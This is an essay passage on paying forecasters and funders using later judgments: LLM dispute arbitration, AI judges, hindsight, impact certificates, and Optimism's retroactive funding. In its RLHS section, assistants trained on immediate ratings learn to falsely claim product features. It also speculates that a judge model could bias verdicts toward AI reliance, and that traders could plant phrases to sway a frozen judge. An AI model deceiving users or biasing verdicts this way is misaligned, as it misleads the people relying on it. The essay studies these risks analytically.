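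Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to rule on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They ran each model three times on every question and took the majority ruling.

| Model | Agreed with the official result | Gave the same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
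| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o with search | 71% | 86% |

The search version of GPT-4o was more consistent than the ordinary one but agreed with the official result less often, so an organiser shouldn't take consistency as a sign of accuracy. Agreement with the official result may not show accuracy either, because that result can come from a vote of token holders, who may have been wrong. For example, a model that ruled that Zelenskyy wore a suit would count as mistaken. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but a model that didn't follow the instruction could have found the result online.

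In a second test, Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which were later disputed, and asked them to predict which ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, and seldom from the wording. If so, the ministry cannot rely on a model in 2026 to screen out questions that will be disputed in 2046.

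Whether it was wise to fund programme A is harder still, because there is no record to find or vote to match. The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth and how heavily to count deaths far in the future. If the ministry doesn't state those weights in the question, the model will supply its own, which may change with the wording. The model will probably also give a confident verdict on what programme B would have done, whether or not the evidence supports one. Asking for a probability would be safer. If the model gives 70%, the organiser can add 0.7 times the score each forecaster would get for a Yes to 0.3 times the score for a No. A forecaster then does best by reporting the probability she expects the model to give.

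Language models also tend to grade their own writing more favourably. The three studies above could not detect this because their judges ruled on events, not advice. A ministry that asks a model whether an AI adviser reasoned well in 2026 should hide which model gave the advice and have someone restate it in neutral language. This would hide the style, but the judging model might still favour the advice because it would have reasoned the same way.

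### Hindsight and greater ability

The ministry could write its question now and leave it for a stronger model to answer in 2036 or 2046. That model would have information about what happened in the meantime, and it would be better than a 2026 model at working out what the evidence implies. The table shows how much each advantage would help with the ministry's questions.

| Question | Hindsight | Greater ability |
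|---|---|---|
| Did the resistant share of infections stop rising by 2029? | Nearly settles it | Adds little |
| Did deaths fall by 20%? | Essential | Helps to fill gaps in the records |
| What would programme B have done? | Helps if other countries tried B | Helps, but leaves real uncertainty |
| Did the 2026 advice follow from the evidence available in 2026? | Can mislead | Decisive |
| Was programme A worth the money? | Shows costs and results | Cannot choose the values |

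A capable enough model can answer some questions without waiting for any event. If a much better model arrives in 2028, the ministry can ask it whether the adviser misread the trials it cited. The ministry could then start scoring advisers on their reasoning almost two decades before it can score them on deaths.

Hindsight can help a judge answer such questions, but it can also bias the judgment. An adviser may have been right to give A a 70% chance of success even if A then failed, but a judge who knows about the failure is more likely to find flaws in the adviser's reasoning. The ministry could give one copy of the judge only documents from before 2027 and give another copy all the documents. But a model trained in 2036 will have learned the outcome from its training data, so withholding later documents will not be enough. Someone would have to train a strong model only on text from before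 2027.

Neither advantage can replace data that nobody collected. If hospitals don't store bacterial samples and record which drugs failed, even the most capable model will have to estimate 2026 deaths from the same patchy sources that epidemiologists use now. Storing samples and raw records is probably the most useful thing the ministry could do to help a later judge.

### Betting on the verdict of historians

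Robin Hanson proposed something similar long before AI models could settle such questions. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) argued that universities reward scientists for being popular when they should reward them for being right. Hanson wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions, so that funders could choose the questions without choosing the people or methods. He later suggested that a consensus in the distant future could settle the bets, which would count only if a consensus formed.

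He also made a related proposal for betting on historians' verdicts. In Overcoming Bias' *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, he gives three reasons for waiting for their judgment. Historians will know which lines of research proved fruitful, they will have better tools, and compound interest will have made them rich. One dollar growing at 7% a year after inflation becomes about a million dollars in 204 years.

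Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures* describes a cheaper version for authors who think they are underrated. An author pays $10 to enter a work. At 3% a year, this grows to about $190 in a century, and if historians evaluate only one work in a hundred, they can spend roughly $19,000 on each one they evaluate. Hanson would have the historians divide a fixed total of attention among the works, so that they can't give every sponsor top marks. A work would deserve more attention than it got if the extra attention would have led the world to valuable truths sooner.

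AI lowers the cost of verdicts. When Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting system about the common cold, the answer took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that price, the ministry would not need a century of interest to pay for verdicts, and it could have every question judged several times. The remaining reasons to wait are that later judges would have hindsight and better tools.

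A reader of Hanson's post objected that posterity isn't neutral. People whose ideas win gain status, and later generations go on admiring them. An American who argued in the 1770s for staying with Britain would hardly get a fairer hearing in the United States today. Someone replied that some biases do last for a very long time but others fade, so a neglected author may still have better chances with posterity than with contemporaries.

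This objection applies with some force to the ministry. If it funds A, by 2046 hundreds of researchers will have built careers on A, and most of the published evidence will be about A. A model trained on that literature may treat A as the natural choice and B as an eccentric one. A more capable model would be better at detecting the imbalance, but it would still lack the evidence about B that was never collected.

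### From historians to AI judges

Ozzie Gooen, who also proposed the random audits discussed under panels, has suggested using a standard AI system to settle subjective questions. Instead of asking whether people will generally consider a project a failure, the organiser would ask what a named system will conclude on a given date, averaged over 20 runs. Forecasters could test how the system would rule by giving it invented accounts of the future, which they can't do with a human judge. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but it doesn't remove a bias that all 20 runs share.

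In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related idea from AI safety called recursive reward modelling. AI systems are often trained with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate the system's work, and the predicted ratings guide the training. This method fails when people can no longer tell good work from bad. In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI assistants to help them evaluate work. They then use those assistants to evaluate and train a more capable system, which helps them do the same for the next one.

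The later judge has an easier task in one respect, because a model in 2036 would be reviewing the work of a weaker adviser. Recursive reward modelling instead needs a team of people and weaker models to supervise a stronger one. The 2036 model might easily spot a trick that fooled everyone in 2026. But people in 2036 will still have to decide whether to believe a judge stronger than they are, which is the original problem of supervising a stronger model.

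### Choosing the judge in advance

The ministry could name a particular model today. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes this for betting markets in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on the website of the investment firm a16z crypto. Anyone creating a contract would also record on a blockchain the exact model version, its instructions and the sources it may consult. Traders could inspect all of this before betting, and nobody could change it afterwards. Hall accepts that models misread articles and invent facts, but he considers predictability more important than perfection because he thinks traders can allow for a known model's faults.

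Using a frozen model as the judge is only a proposal, and it suits contracts that last months better than questions that last decades. Companies retire their models, so the ministry would have to keep a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a working machine to run them on. In 2046 the model could read about the intervening years, but it would reason no better than it did in 2026.

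Choosing the AI judge in advance and keeping it unchanged also gives everyone with money at stake years to study it. A trader could run a private copy thousands of times to find phrases that sway it, then publish articles containing them. Even honest forecasters would spend time studying the model's quirks instead of resistance. Hall's essay concedes that people might plant stories in the sources a model reads, and recommends a wide range of sources for that reason.

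The alternative is to name "the best model available in 2046". This judge would have both advantages, and nobody could practise on it beforehand. But people will disagree about which model is best, and companies whose models are candidates will have a stake in the choice. The answer may depend on whether "best" means best at mathematics, best at medicine or most honest. Forecasters in 2026 would have to predict the verdict of a model they cannot examine, though if they expect it to be a very good judge, they can simply predict the true answer to the question.

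A compromise would set the procedure now and leave the choice of model until later. The ministry could write the instructions, list the evidence that the judge must see, and say who will choose the models and by what tests. It could require at least three models from different developers, with a human panel to decide if they disagree. It could also run the frozen model of 2026 on the same evidence, to see whether the newer models' greater ability made much difference to the answer and, if it did, to give people a specific argument to examine.

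### Why the later judge might be wrong

A later model is unlikely to be independent of the adviser, because developers train new models partly on the output of earlier ones and on the same textbooks. If the adviser overestimated the effect of hospital hygiene because the literature overstates it, the judge may repeat the mistake. Hindsight corrects this where someone recorded the outcome, since a count of deaths doesn't depend on anyone's theory. It helps much less in judging what B would have done, where the judge has to rely on the same kind of reasoning as the adviser. Choosing a judge from another developer would help somewhat, though in Kota's study the errors of models from three different companies were still closely correlated.

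a16z crypto counts it as an advantage that a language model owns no tokens and takes no bribes. That is true of the model, but its developer may have a great deal to gain. If the adviser and the judge come from the same company, a verdict that the adviser was wrong would be bad for business, and the company controls the judge's training. A rival's model would have the opposite problem. The judge may also have a stake in a less familiar sense. A model trained to be helpful and well regarded might avoid conclusions that make people trust AI advice less, and a model with goals of its own might prefer verdicts that lead governments to rely on AI more. Nobody can rule this out for a model that doesn't exist yet.

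People can also tamper with the evidence. Hall describes a Polymarket-style contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A judge that searches the web in 2046 will find twenty years of text written by people who knew the judge would search for it. Some of that text may come from the adviser itself, or from other AI systems that can write thousands of plausible articles a day. The best defence is probably to archive evidence as it appears, with dates and signatures, so that the judge can distinguish a hospital's 2031 report from an article written in 2045 to discredit it. The question about road-safety grants shows how useful an archive can be even after three months.

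Forecasts can also bias the verdict. If there is a public market on what the judge will decide, a judge with web access will find the price and may treat it as evidence. The verdict would then drift towards the market's forecast, making the forecasters appear more accurate than they were. The organiser should prevent the judge from seeing the market's history, which is easier if the judge searches a sealed archive instead of the open web.

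The hardest objection to answer is that people need a reason to believe the judge. They can compare its verdicts with known outcomes, but a model can be excellent at finding recorded facts and still be poor at counterfactuals. The ministry could adapt a test that Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias, which first has separate teams of historians rank works from several centuries ago to see how closely they agree. In a companion post, he suggests repeating the exercise a decade or two later to measure how much opinions drift. The ministry could have several present models judge health programmes from the 1990s, then have their successors judge the same programmes every few years. If the verdicts keep changing as models improve, the ministry shouldn't treat the verdict of 2046 as final. If the verdicts stabilise, that is mildly encouraging, though the models could all be making the same mistake.

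### A price today

A judge's verdict in 2036 doesn't help the ministry reward forecasters in 2026 or decide what to do now. Hanson proposes a betting market, in which the current price of a contract serves as an estimate of the later verdict.

The delay pushes the price below the probability that traders assign. Suppose a contract pays $100 in 2036 if the judge rules that A is working, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even a certain $100 is worth only about $68 today, so a trader who believes the chance is 60% will pay at most about $41. Someone who reads the price as a probability would put the chance at 41%. The exchange can fix this by investing the stakes and passing the returns on to the winners.

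Long contracts also attract few traders. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI forecasters will solve this by making research almost free, so that hundreds of them can trade on questions too small to interest a human expert. The author also expects markets to remain useful because AI systems will sometimes disagree, whether from biased training or government pressure. A market would combine their views into one public price, and people could trust the systems that win money from the others. This seems right for ordinary questions, but when a contract depends on a later judge's verdict, the winners are the systems that best predict the judge, including any bias it has.

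Without a market, the ministry could ask a present model to predict the later verdict and pay forecasters according to how close they come to that prediction. This penalises anyone who has information the model lacks. Updating the prediction regularly would reduce the problem. Suppose a forecaster says 40% in 2026, when the model's prediction is 60%. Her squared error is 0.04. If a better model with two more years of data predicts 45% in 2028, her error falls to 0.0025. If the ministry holds back part of the payment for each update, forecasters have a reason to anticipate the predictions of later models with more information. They still have no reason to correct for a mistake that they expect every model to make until 2046.

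Astral Codex Ten also points out that people can ask an AI forecaster the causal question they mean, such as what would happen if the government chose B with all else equal, even though nobody can grade the answer. An AI system with no money at stake can answer in the intended spirit, whereas a human trader would look for a loophole in the wording. FutureSearch added the feature after seeing a draft of the post. This is convenient for the ministry, but the answer is still advice, and the ministry can no more check it than it could the adviser's original claim about B. A promise that a later model will review these answers would give developers some reason to take care with them.

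### Training on simulated hindsight

AI developers face the same delay. They want to train models to give advice that works out well, but they cannot wait ten years for each result. Instead, they usually ask people to rate the advice as soon as they receive it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to raise people's hopes, because an immediate rating reflects the person's prediction of how the advice will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction.

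Their remedy is to simulate the outcome before asking for the rating. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. Another model then works out what happens next, for example whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needed. The evaluator rates the assistant after seeing this result. In most of the experiments, the evaluator was a language model standing in for a person. The assistants were two small models from Meta's Llama family.

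The researchers measured how well customers really did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their true score fell below zero, because the assistant had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When it trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

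In a test of the trained assistants, 200 people rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

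The first row matters most for the ministry. People who had just received the advice could not tell the misleading assistant from the honest one, and slightly preferred the misleading one. An official's impression of an AI adviser at the end of a meeting may be just as unreliable. The effect of training with simulated hindsight also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the average score was 0.50 after this training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.44 before either.

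Liang and colleagues also show in theory that the method can work even if the simulator is the assistant's own model of the world, as long as the simulator doesn't see what the assistant told the customer. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, because that can't make the simulator more wrong.

That removes one source of error, but the simulator itself can still be wrong. If it wrongly predicts that programme A works, training will reward even an honest adviser for recommending A. This problem hardly arose in the shopping experiments, because the outcome depended on a fact already in the product data. No such data exist for deaths in 2046, and the researchers say that outcomes with many stages over a long period will need more elaborate simulations. A simulation run in 2026 also has no information from later years. It can prevent training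 from rewarding an adviser for raising false hopes, but only a judge who has seen the real outcome can correct an error that the adviser and the simulator share.

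## How do impact certificates and retroactive funding reward results judged afterwards?

Retroactive funding pays people for work after a funder has seen what it achieved, whereas the schemes described so far pay for forecasts. A foundation could promise to pay a charity in 2036 for the deaths it had prevented by running programme A in ten districts, and to pay nothing if the programme had failed. But the charity has to pay its nurses in 2026. Impact certificates let investors provide that money before the foundation pays.

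### How a certificate works

Suppose the charity needs $1 million. It issues 10,000 certificates, each a claim to one ten-thousandth of the credit for the programme, and sells them to investors for $100 apiece. In 2036 the foundation studies the results and offers to buy the certificates at a price based on what the programme achieved. If it thinks the programme did $5 million worth of good, it pays $500 per certificate, so the investors make a profit and the foundation owns the credit. If it thinks the programme did nothing, the investors lose their money. In either case, the foundation didn't have to predict in 2026 which charities would succeed.

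The investors did have to guess the foundation's later verdict, so a certificate's early price is a forecast of that verdict. If an investor sees a 40% chance of the $5 million verdict and thinks certificates will otherwise be worthless, she puts the expected value of each at $200 in 2036. Money earning 7% a year roughly doubles in ten years, so she would pay about $102 for a certificate today.

The price is hard to read as a forecast, because an 80% chance of a $2.5 million verdict would produce the same price. It is also a forecast of what the foundation will do, and only indirectly of deaths. If resistance falls as hoped but the foundation has lost interest in infectious disease by 2036, the certificates may be worthless. Investors can also sell to one another before then, so prices track results only if everyone expects a final buyer who cares about results.

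### Why judge afterwards?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed impact certificates in 2014, with the rule that a buyer should value a certificate at whatever she would have paid to make the work happen. *Projections vs. Evaluations* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) gives four reasons for buying only finished work. Finding out what a project did is easier than predicting what it will do. The funder doesn't have to check that people are spending a grant as they promised. People who want money are rewarded for good work rather than for good grant applications. The evaluations also produce useful information about past work.

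They acknowledge that someone still has to provide the initial money, which often depends on a large funder's prediction. A small project can grow step by step as it succeeds, or the people doing the work can finance it themselves. Neither route would quickly get programme A into hundreds of hospitals.

P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reprints the best-known version of the argument, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made in 2021. He thinks people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. He expects an ordinary vote to settle disagreements about the past reasonably well, and would leave predicting the future to investors. This is plausible for software that thousands of people already use, but less so for programme A, because judging its effect in 2036 will still require estimating what would have happened without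 it.

In 2022 Protocol Labs, a technology company, described hypercerts, a standard format for impact certificates. Each hypercert records who did the work and when, which effects the claim covers, and over what period. The period would matter to the ministry, since a claim to the deaths prevented by 2031 is worth a different amount from a claim to those prevented by 2046. Owners can also split a hypercert, so that one funder buys a project's carbon savings and another buys its health benefits.

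Protocol Labs expects evaluations to be franker under retroactive funding. After an ordinary grant, neither the funder nor the charity wants to hear that the money did no good. A retroactive funder is still deciding what to buy, so it wants to know which projects did no good and has no use for an evaluator who praises everything. That seems right, though the charity and its investors could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the evaluator's opinion.

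*Retrospective Impact Funding*, part of the Hypercerts documentation, adds that paying afterwards is worthwhile only if uncertainty shrinks in the meantime. If the foundation will know no more in 2036 than in 2026, a grant is simpler.

### The price floor

A certificate's price cannot fall below zero, because its owner owes nothing if the project does harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that investors will therefore pay for projects that everyone expects to be harmful.

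Suppose a laboratory wants to release engineered viruses that kill resistant bacteria in hospital drains. The viruses are equally likely to work or to make things worse by spreading resistance genes. The foundation pays $1,000 for each unit of good (the numbers are invented).

| Outcome | Chance | Good done | Value of the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viruses work | 50% | +100 | $100,000 |
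| They spread resistance | 50% | −200 | $0 |
| Average | | −50 | $50,000 |

Even if they were mistaken about nothing, investors would pay up to $50,000 for this project, although it does 50 units of harm on average. Sceptics can't correct the price by betting against the certificates, because the certificates are worth $50,000 on average, so anyone who sells them for less will lose money on average.

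Ordinary grants have a milder version of this problem, because a bad project needs only one enthusiastic funder. But that funder has to believe the project is good on balance, while an investor in certificates only has to believe it might turn out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work that could accidentally cause a catastrophe, such as dangerous experiments in virology or machine learning. They add that people who set up a market could later sell certificates for doing so, and would pay nothing if the market did harm. They would therefore fund such work only with ordinary grants made in advance.

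### Paying for impact as it looked in advance

Denis Drescher, who was building a market of this kind, proposed that funders pay no more than a project's expected value before it started, even if its results turned out to be worth more. The viruses had an expected value of −50, so the foundation would pay nothing even if they worked, and investors who expected this would not invest.

This simple form of the rule also underpays good projects. Suppose another project has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or none, so its expected value is 50 units, or $50,000. If it succeeds, the foundation pays $50,000 instead of $100,000, and if it fails, the foundation pays nothing. The average payment is only $25,000, so investors won't fund the project if it costs $30,000, even though it is worth doing. The foundation could avoid this by using the advance estimate only to rule out projects that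 looked harmful at the start, and paying in full for the results of the rest. Drescher's version is more complicated, partly because a simple rule would let people start a safe project and then add a dangerous part to it.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would follow such a rule. "Buy impact that you like" is easier to explain and more attractive to a new funder, and nobody can stop a person with money from buying certificates. The most generous buyer sets the price, so careful buyers can't offset the effect of a careless one. Suppose there are twenty possible buyers in 2036, each with an independent 5% chance of ignoring the rule. The chance that at least one ignores it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the virus certificates would still be worth about $32,000.

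Even a buyer who tries to follow the rule may get it wrong, because by 2036 everyone will know that the viruses worked, and hindsight will make the original plan look safer than it was. The foundation could guard against this by having forecasters estimate the project's expected value before it begins and sealing the estimate. But it would then have to pay for a prediction on every project, the expense Christiano and Grace wanted to avoid.

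A commenter on the post suggested collateral instead. The laboratory, or its investors, would deposit money that the foundation could destroy if the project did harm. The investors would refuse to take part if the deposit were $200,000, because they would lose $50,000 on average, but with a $60,000 deposit they would still gain $20,000 on average. A large enough deposit works for harms of this size, but nobody could deposit enough to cover a pandemic. Others proposed compulsory insurance, which would require the insurer to estimate the danger in advance. The laboratory would have to buy the policy before it started work, when it might not yet have thought of selling certificates.

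Drescher's team replied that prize contests already reward good results without penalising bad ones, and that anyone can already offer a reward for whatever they like. This is a fair defence of a small market whose managers can remove a dangerous project, but it doesn't answer the objection when a single failure could be disastrous. The Hypercerts documentation advises against retrospective funding for any project that could do significant harm.

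### The 2015 Impact Purchase

Christiano and Grace tried the idea in 2015, planning to spend $10,000 over the year on finished work. The first round drew eight submissions, according to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). The organisers declined to evaluate three. They found it too hard to separate teaching at a summer programme from other people's work on the programme, or arranging a translation from translating it, and they could not put a value on mentoring. They evaluated the other five and bought shares in two.

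One purchase was half of a blog post on whether matching donations leads people to give more. The buyers estimated that a full understanding of the subject would bring in an extra $6,000 a year for charities in their circle. They judged that the post supplied a thirtieth of that understanding and that the benefit would last three years, which gave a value of $600. They used such figures only to compare submissions, and they paid for their half at a rate of $1,200 for the whole post. The post was already public, but each step in the calculation was still a guess, and the three-year duration was a prediction.

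Buyers could also disagree widely about the value of the same finished work. In the third round, the organisers bought a share of the credit for founding an effective altruism group in Melbourne at a price that valued all of the credit at $119,000. Another buyer in that round paid a price that valued it at $50,000.

The evaluations were expensive relative to the sums involved. The organisers had spent $5,000 by the last round, and *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) announced a simpler process for the rest. Sellers would send one sentence and an asking price, and the two sides might haggle. The earlier auction rules had tried to give sellers a reason to state their honest price, but the organisers gave this up because it made the process much more expensive for everyone and could never work well with several buyers over several rounds.

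The sellers had already done their work, and no investors had backed them beforehand. So the trial tested whether a funder could value past work, but not whether an early price could predict that valuation.

### The Astral Codex Ten mini-grants

A 2023 trial did include investors. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and the forecasting site Manifold promised to pay at least $20,000, after six months, for projects related to forecasting. Investors funded 18 projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that five judges then valued each project and the organisers used the median valuation.

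At the judges' median valuations, 17 of the 18 projects would have lost money for their investors. The organisers then decided that two of these deserved more and raised the total payment by $10,000, which made both profitable. Investors had spent $33,220, and the final payments came to about $31,000. The table compares the two valuations for four of the projects the judges rated highest.

| Project | Investors' valuation | Final valuation |
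|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| A forecasting tournament for students | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| A calculator for sizing bets | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
| A study of forecasts of long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The extra $10,000 shows that investors had to predict much more than the quality of the work. An investor who had predicted the judges' verdict on the tournament exactly would have declined to invest at that price and missed a profit of more than 80%.

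Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he disagreed with many of the investors' choices. They had put $8,000 into subsidising bets on Polymarket, which the judges did not much want. His co-organiser, Austin Chen, replied that a relative of the project's founder had supplied 93% of that money, so it is weak evidence of how outside investors choose. Chen also had conflicting roles in the betting calculator, as an investor, a judge, one of its funders and a likely beneficiary, since it was built for his company's website.

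The market also failed to fund a good project, a news site that displays forecasts. Investors passed on the site because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grantmaker could simply have paid his costs.

The judges disagreed most about a scheme to fund investigative journalism in India with certificates. Their median valuation was $1,000, but one judge valued it at $50,000, more than twice the total that the others had assigned to all 18 projects. That judge explained on Astral Codex Ten that he saw a 5–10% chance of the scheme becoming worth more than $1 million. Since the scheme was unfinished, the judges were predicting its success, just as the investors had. Alexander regretted this and let its founder and main investor either take the $1,000 or keep their certificates and sell them to him when the project finished,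 for between $0 and $10,000.

Several readers complained that investors were betting on the tastes of Alexander and his friends. One suggested that the judges publish a short first impression of every proposal, which would have warned investors against the Polymarket project. Alexander replied that his previous grants round had drawn about 500 applications, and that commenting on them all would take longer than judging them in the usual way. Another reader argued that investors demand extra profit for the risk of misreading a funder, so the funder pays for uncertainty about its own preferences. With many independent funders, that risk would largely average out. Alexander agreed that a real market would need many buyers.

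### When the funder also gives grants

The next round had more possible buyers. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists five, including the following year's ACX Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. They were to consider successful projects after a year. Investors could choose among more than 50 proposals and would receive any winnings as money to give to charity.

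But Alexander had already reviewed the applications. According to *ACX Grants 2024*, the programme page on Manifund, which hosted the market, he gave some applicants grants directly and offered the market to the rest. This makes sense for a grantmaker who wants good work to start at once, but it may leave investors little to gain.

Investors add value by choosing better than the funder can. Suppose each project costs $100,000 and one in five of the funder's choices succeeds. The funder then spends an average of $500,000 per success. If half of an investor's choices succeed, she spends an average of $200,000 per success, and both are better off if the funder buys each success from her for between $200,000 and $500,000. If only one in five of her choices succeeds, she needs at least $500,000 per success to break even, and the funder saves only the effort of choosing.

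Suppose instead that the funder gives grants first. If projects cost $100,000 each and the funder values a success at $500,000, it will fund every project that it thinks has more than a 20% chance of success, leaving investors with the rest. A project with a 15% chance is worth only $75,000 on average, so an investor who agrees with the funder's estimate should not invest. She should invest only if she is confident that the funder has underestimated the project and will later recognize this. Some investors will know a founder or a field well enough to have that confidence, but they are trying to predict the funder's future opinion, which the funder is better placed to do.

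A funder that gave no early grants would leave more for investors, but it would pay more for the obvious successes. If everyone expected a project to succeed, the funder could have backed it early for $100,000, but it might later pay several times that to whoever bought the certificates first.

### Optimism's retroactive funding

Optimism, a group of blockchain networks built on Ethereum, has run by far the largest trial of retroactive funding. It set aside 850 million of its OP tokens to reward work that had already helped its network. Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding Ecosystem*, counts more than 60 million OP paid out over seven rounds. Optimism mostly paid the people who did the work, without using certificates or investors. Its rounds show how hard it is for a funder to judge results consistently, even when much of the evidence is public.

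| Period | What the voters decided | Budget or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4, mid-2024 | How much each measure of success should count | 10 million OP |
| Round 5, later in 2024 | How much each project deserved | 8 million OP |
| First half of 2025 | Which algorithm should divide the money | Up to 8 million OP for application builders |
| From January 2026 | Nothing, because Optimism paused the programme | None |

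In the early rounds, selected voters judged individual projects. Owocki says they tended to reward well-known names over measurable results. Judging was also slow, taking an average of 16 hours per voter in the third round.

In the fourth round, voters chose among 16 measures, such as the number of transactions, and a formula turned their choices into payments. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that voting took two hours on average. Of the voters who answered a survey, 71% thought the new method measured impact more accurately, though they rated the results only 4.8 out of 7. They missed the role of human judgement and worried that builders would learn to inflate the measures.

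Some of the judgement remained but was harder to see. Ten of the 16 measures relied on a model's estimate of which accounts belonged to real people. Some voters thought the model excluded too many genuine users, while others thought it included bots. Voters could also choose logarithmic versions of some measures, which narrow the gap between large and small projects, but Optimism found that many had not understood this effect. Most voters added a bonus for open-source software. Outsiders who audited the 94 projects that had qualified for it found 20 problems, such as missing code or conflicting licences.

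The fifth round went back to judging projects. According to Cervone, whose organisation analysed the votes, Optimism brought in guest voters, divided the projects into categories and took account of voters' expertise. Optimism paid 79 of about 130 applicants. This time the difficulty was that the best projects in rounds five and six earned little more than the weakest, according to the review of the year in Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025*. *Retro Funding 2025* also says that Optimism lacked sufficient evidence that paying out 20 million OP in 2024 had caused significant growth.

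The same review quotes builders who could not rely on the rewards. Each kind of work had one round a year, the rules kept changing, and builders often learned only shortly before a round whether they qualified. This undermines the approach, because a later reward can motivate work today only if people can predict it. An investor would have had the same trouble pricing that work.

In 2025 Optimism therefore moved to continuous rewards. *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025* set out monthly measurement for application builders. Optimism later reported that it earned 3,177 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in the first half of the year and paid these builders the equivalent of 2,713 ETH. In the comparable period for round four, it earned 3,258 ETH and paid 5,820. Optimism presented this as a better return on its money, but a 53% fall in rewards with only a 2% fall in revenue is also what we would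 expect if the rewards made little difference.

Optimism also pointed out that the projects it had funded attracted deposits during those months, while the others lost deposits. That comparison is nearly circular, because the algorithm awarded money partly for the value of deposits. A fair test would have compared the funded projects with similar projects that were not eligible for rewards.

Optimism's *S8 Retro Funding Missions* (2025) proposed a much smaller budget for application builders in the second half of 2025, of up to 1.35 million OP. On 8 January 2026, its *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would not run for at least twelve months. Optimism said it might use some or all of the roughly 775 million OP left in reserve for other purposes. It wanted to focus on its core software and business customers, and had concluded that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient.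 Its *Guide to Season 9* (2026) also ended the organisation's other experiments in letting the community award grants. In June, its *Governance Update #12* indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, which had governed the retroactive awards.

Optimism's pause shows that investors in long-dated certificates would be relying on the buyer's continued willingness to pay. Anyone who started work in 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 had more reason to worry about that than about the quality of their work. Protocol Labs suggests that funders bind themselves by law or through a contract enforced by software, which would be essential for a promise due in 2046. The pause doesn't show that retroactive funding fails, since Optimism had changed its strategy as well as its view of the programme. Owocki, writing three months later, lists other networks that have adopted the idea, including Filecoin and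 Celo.

### Algorithms that propose and juries that check

Under its plan for 2025, Optimism would use a formula to propose how to divide the money, and people who knew the field would examine the result and adjust the formula. In *Retro Funding S7*, cerv1.eth explained that citizens voted on rival algorithms for developer tools rather than on projects. These algorithms were weighted sums of public measures, which voters could read and question.

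Deep funding, a scheme Buterin has backed, aims to divide money among the many software projects that Ethereum depends on. Competing AI models first propose how much of the credit for one project belongs to each of the others it relies on. Human jurors estimate the same shares for a small sample of cases, and the models that come closest to the jurors' answers determine the payments.

The ministry could use a similar method to reward 200 local health projects. These form 19,900 pairs, far too many for a panel of doctors to discuss. Several AI models could estimate which project in each pair did more good and by how much. The doctors would then judge 100 randomly chosen pairs to check the models' estimates.

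With a sample of 100 pairs, the ministry can use the doctors' judgments to reject a poor model, but not to reliably pick the best of several good ones. If one model agrees with the doctors on 80 pairs and another on 75, the difference could easily be luck.

Like forecasters paid on a panel's verdict, the models do best by matching the jury's mistakes. If the doctors favour well-known hospitals, the winning model will also favour them across all 200 projects. The ministry could check for this bias by hiding the projects' names from some of the doctors and comparing their answers with those of the other doctors.

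### How long the funders waited

These funders all waited far less than the twenty years that the ministry's question about deaths would require. Astral Codex Ten's judges ruled after six months, and the plan for the 2024 round was to wait a year. Voting in Optimism's fourth round began less than nine months after the start of the period it covered and less than four weeks after the end.

Judging a slow project early still requires a forecast. The Maryland classes did well, drawing 60 students when the teacher had expected about ten, but their value depended on what those students would do over their careers. Alexander roughly estimated that value at $100,000 by guessing how many students would stay committed and what they would give or achieve. The median judge put it at $7,500, and waiting six months had done little to show which figure was closer. Alexander compared the sale to early investors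 in a young company selling their shares to later ones, long before anyone knows what the company will earn. He wanted to learn from the trial quickly, so he could not delay the judging until the students graduated.

Early judging also favours projects that show results early. If a foundation will buy certificates in 2031, investors will prefer a hygiene campaign with results by 2030 to research on a new antibiotic, even if the research would save more lives by 2046. Early judging can also worsen the effects of the price floor. A programme that gives antibiotics to every patient before surgery might reduce deaths for five years while breeding resistance that kills more people later. The foundation would have paid the programme's investors in full before the harm appeared.

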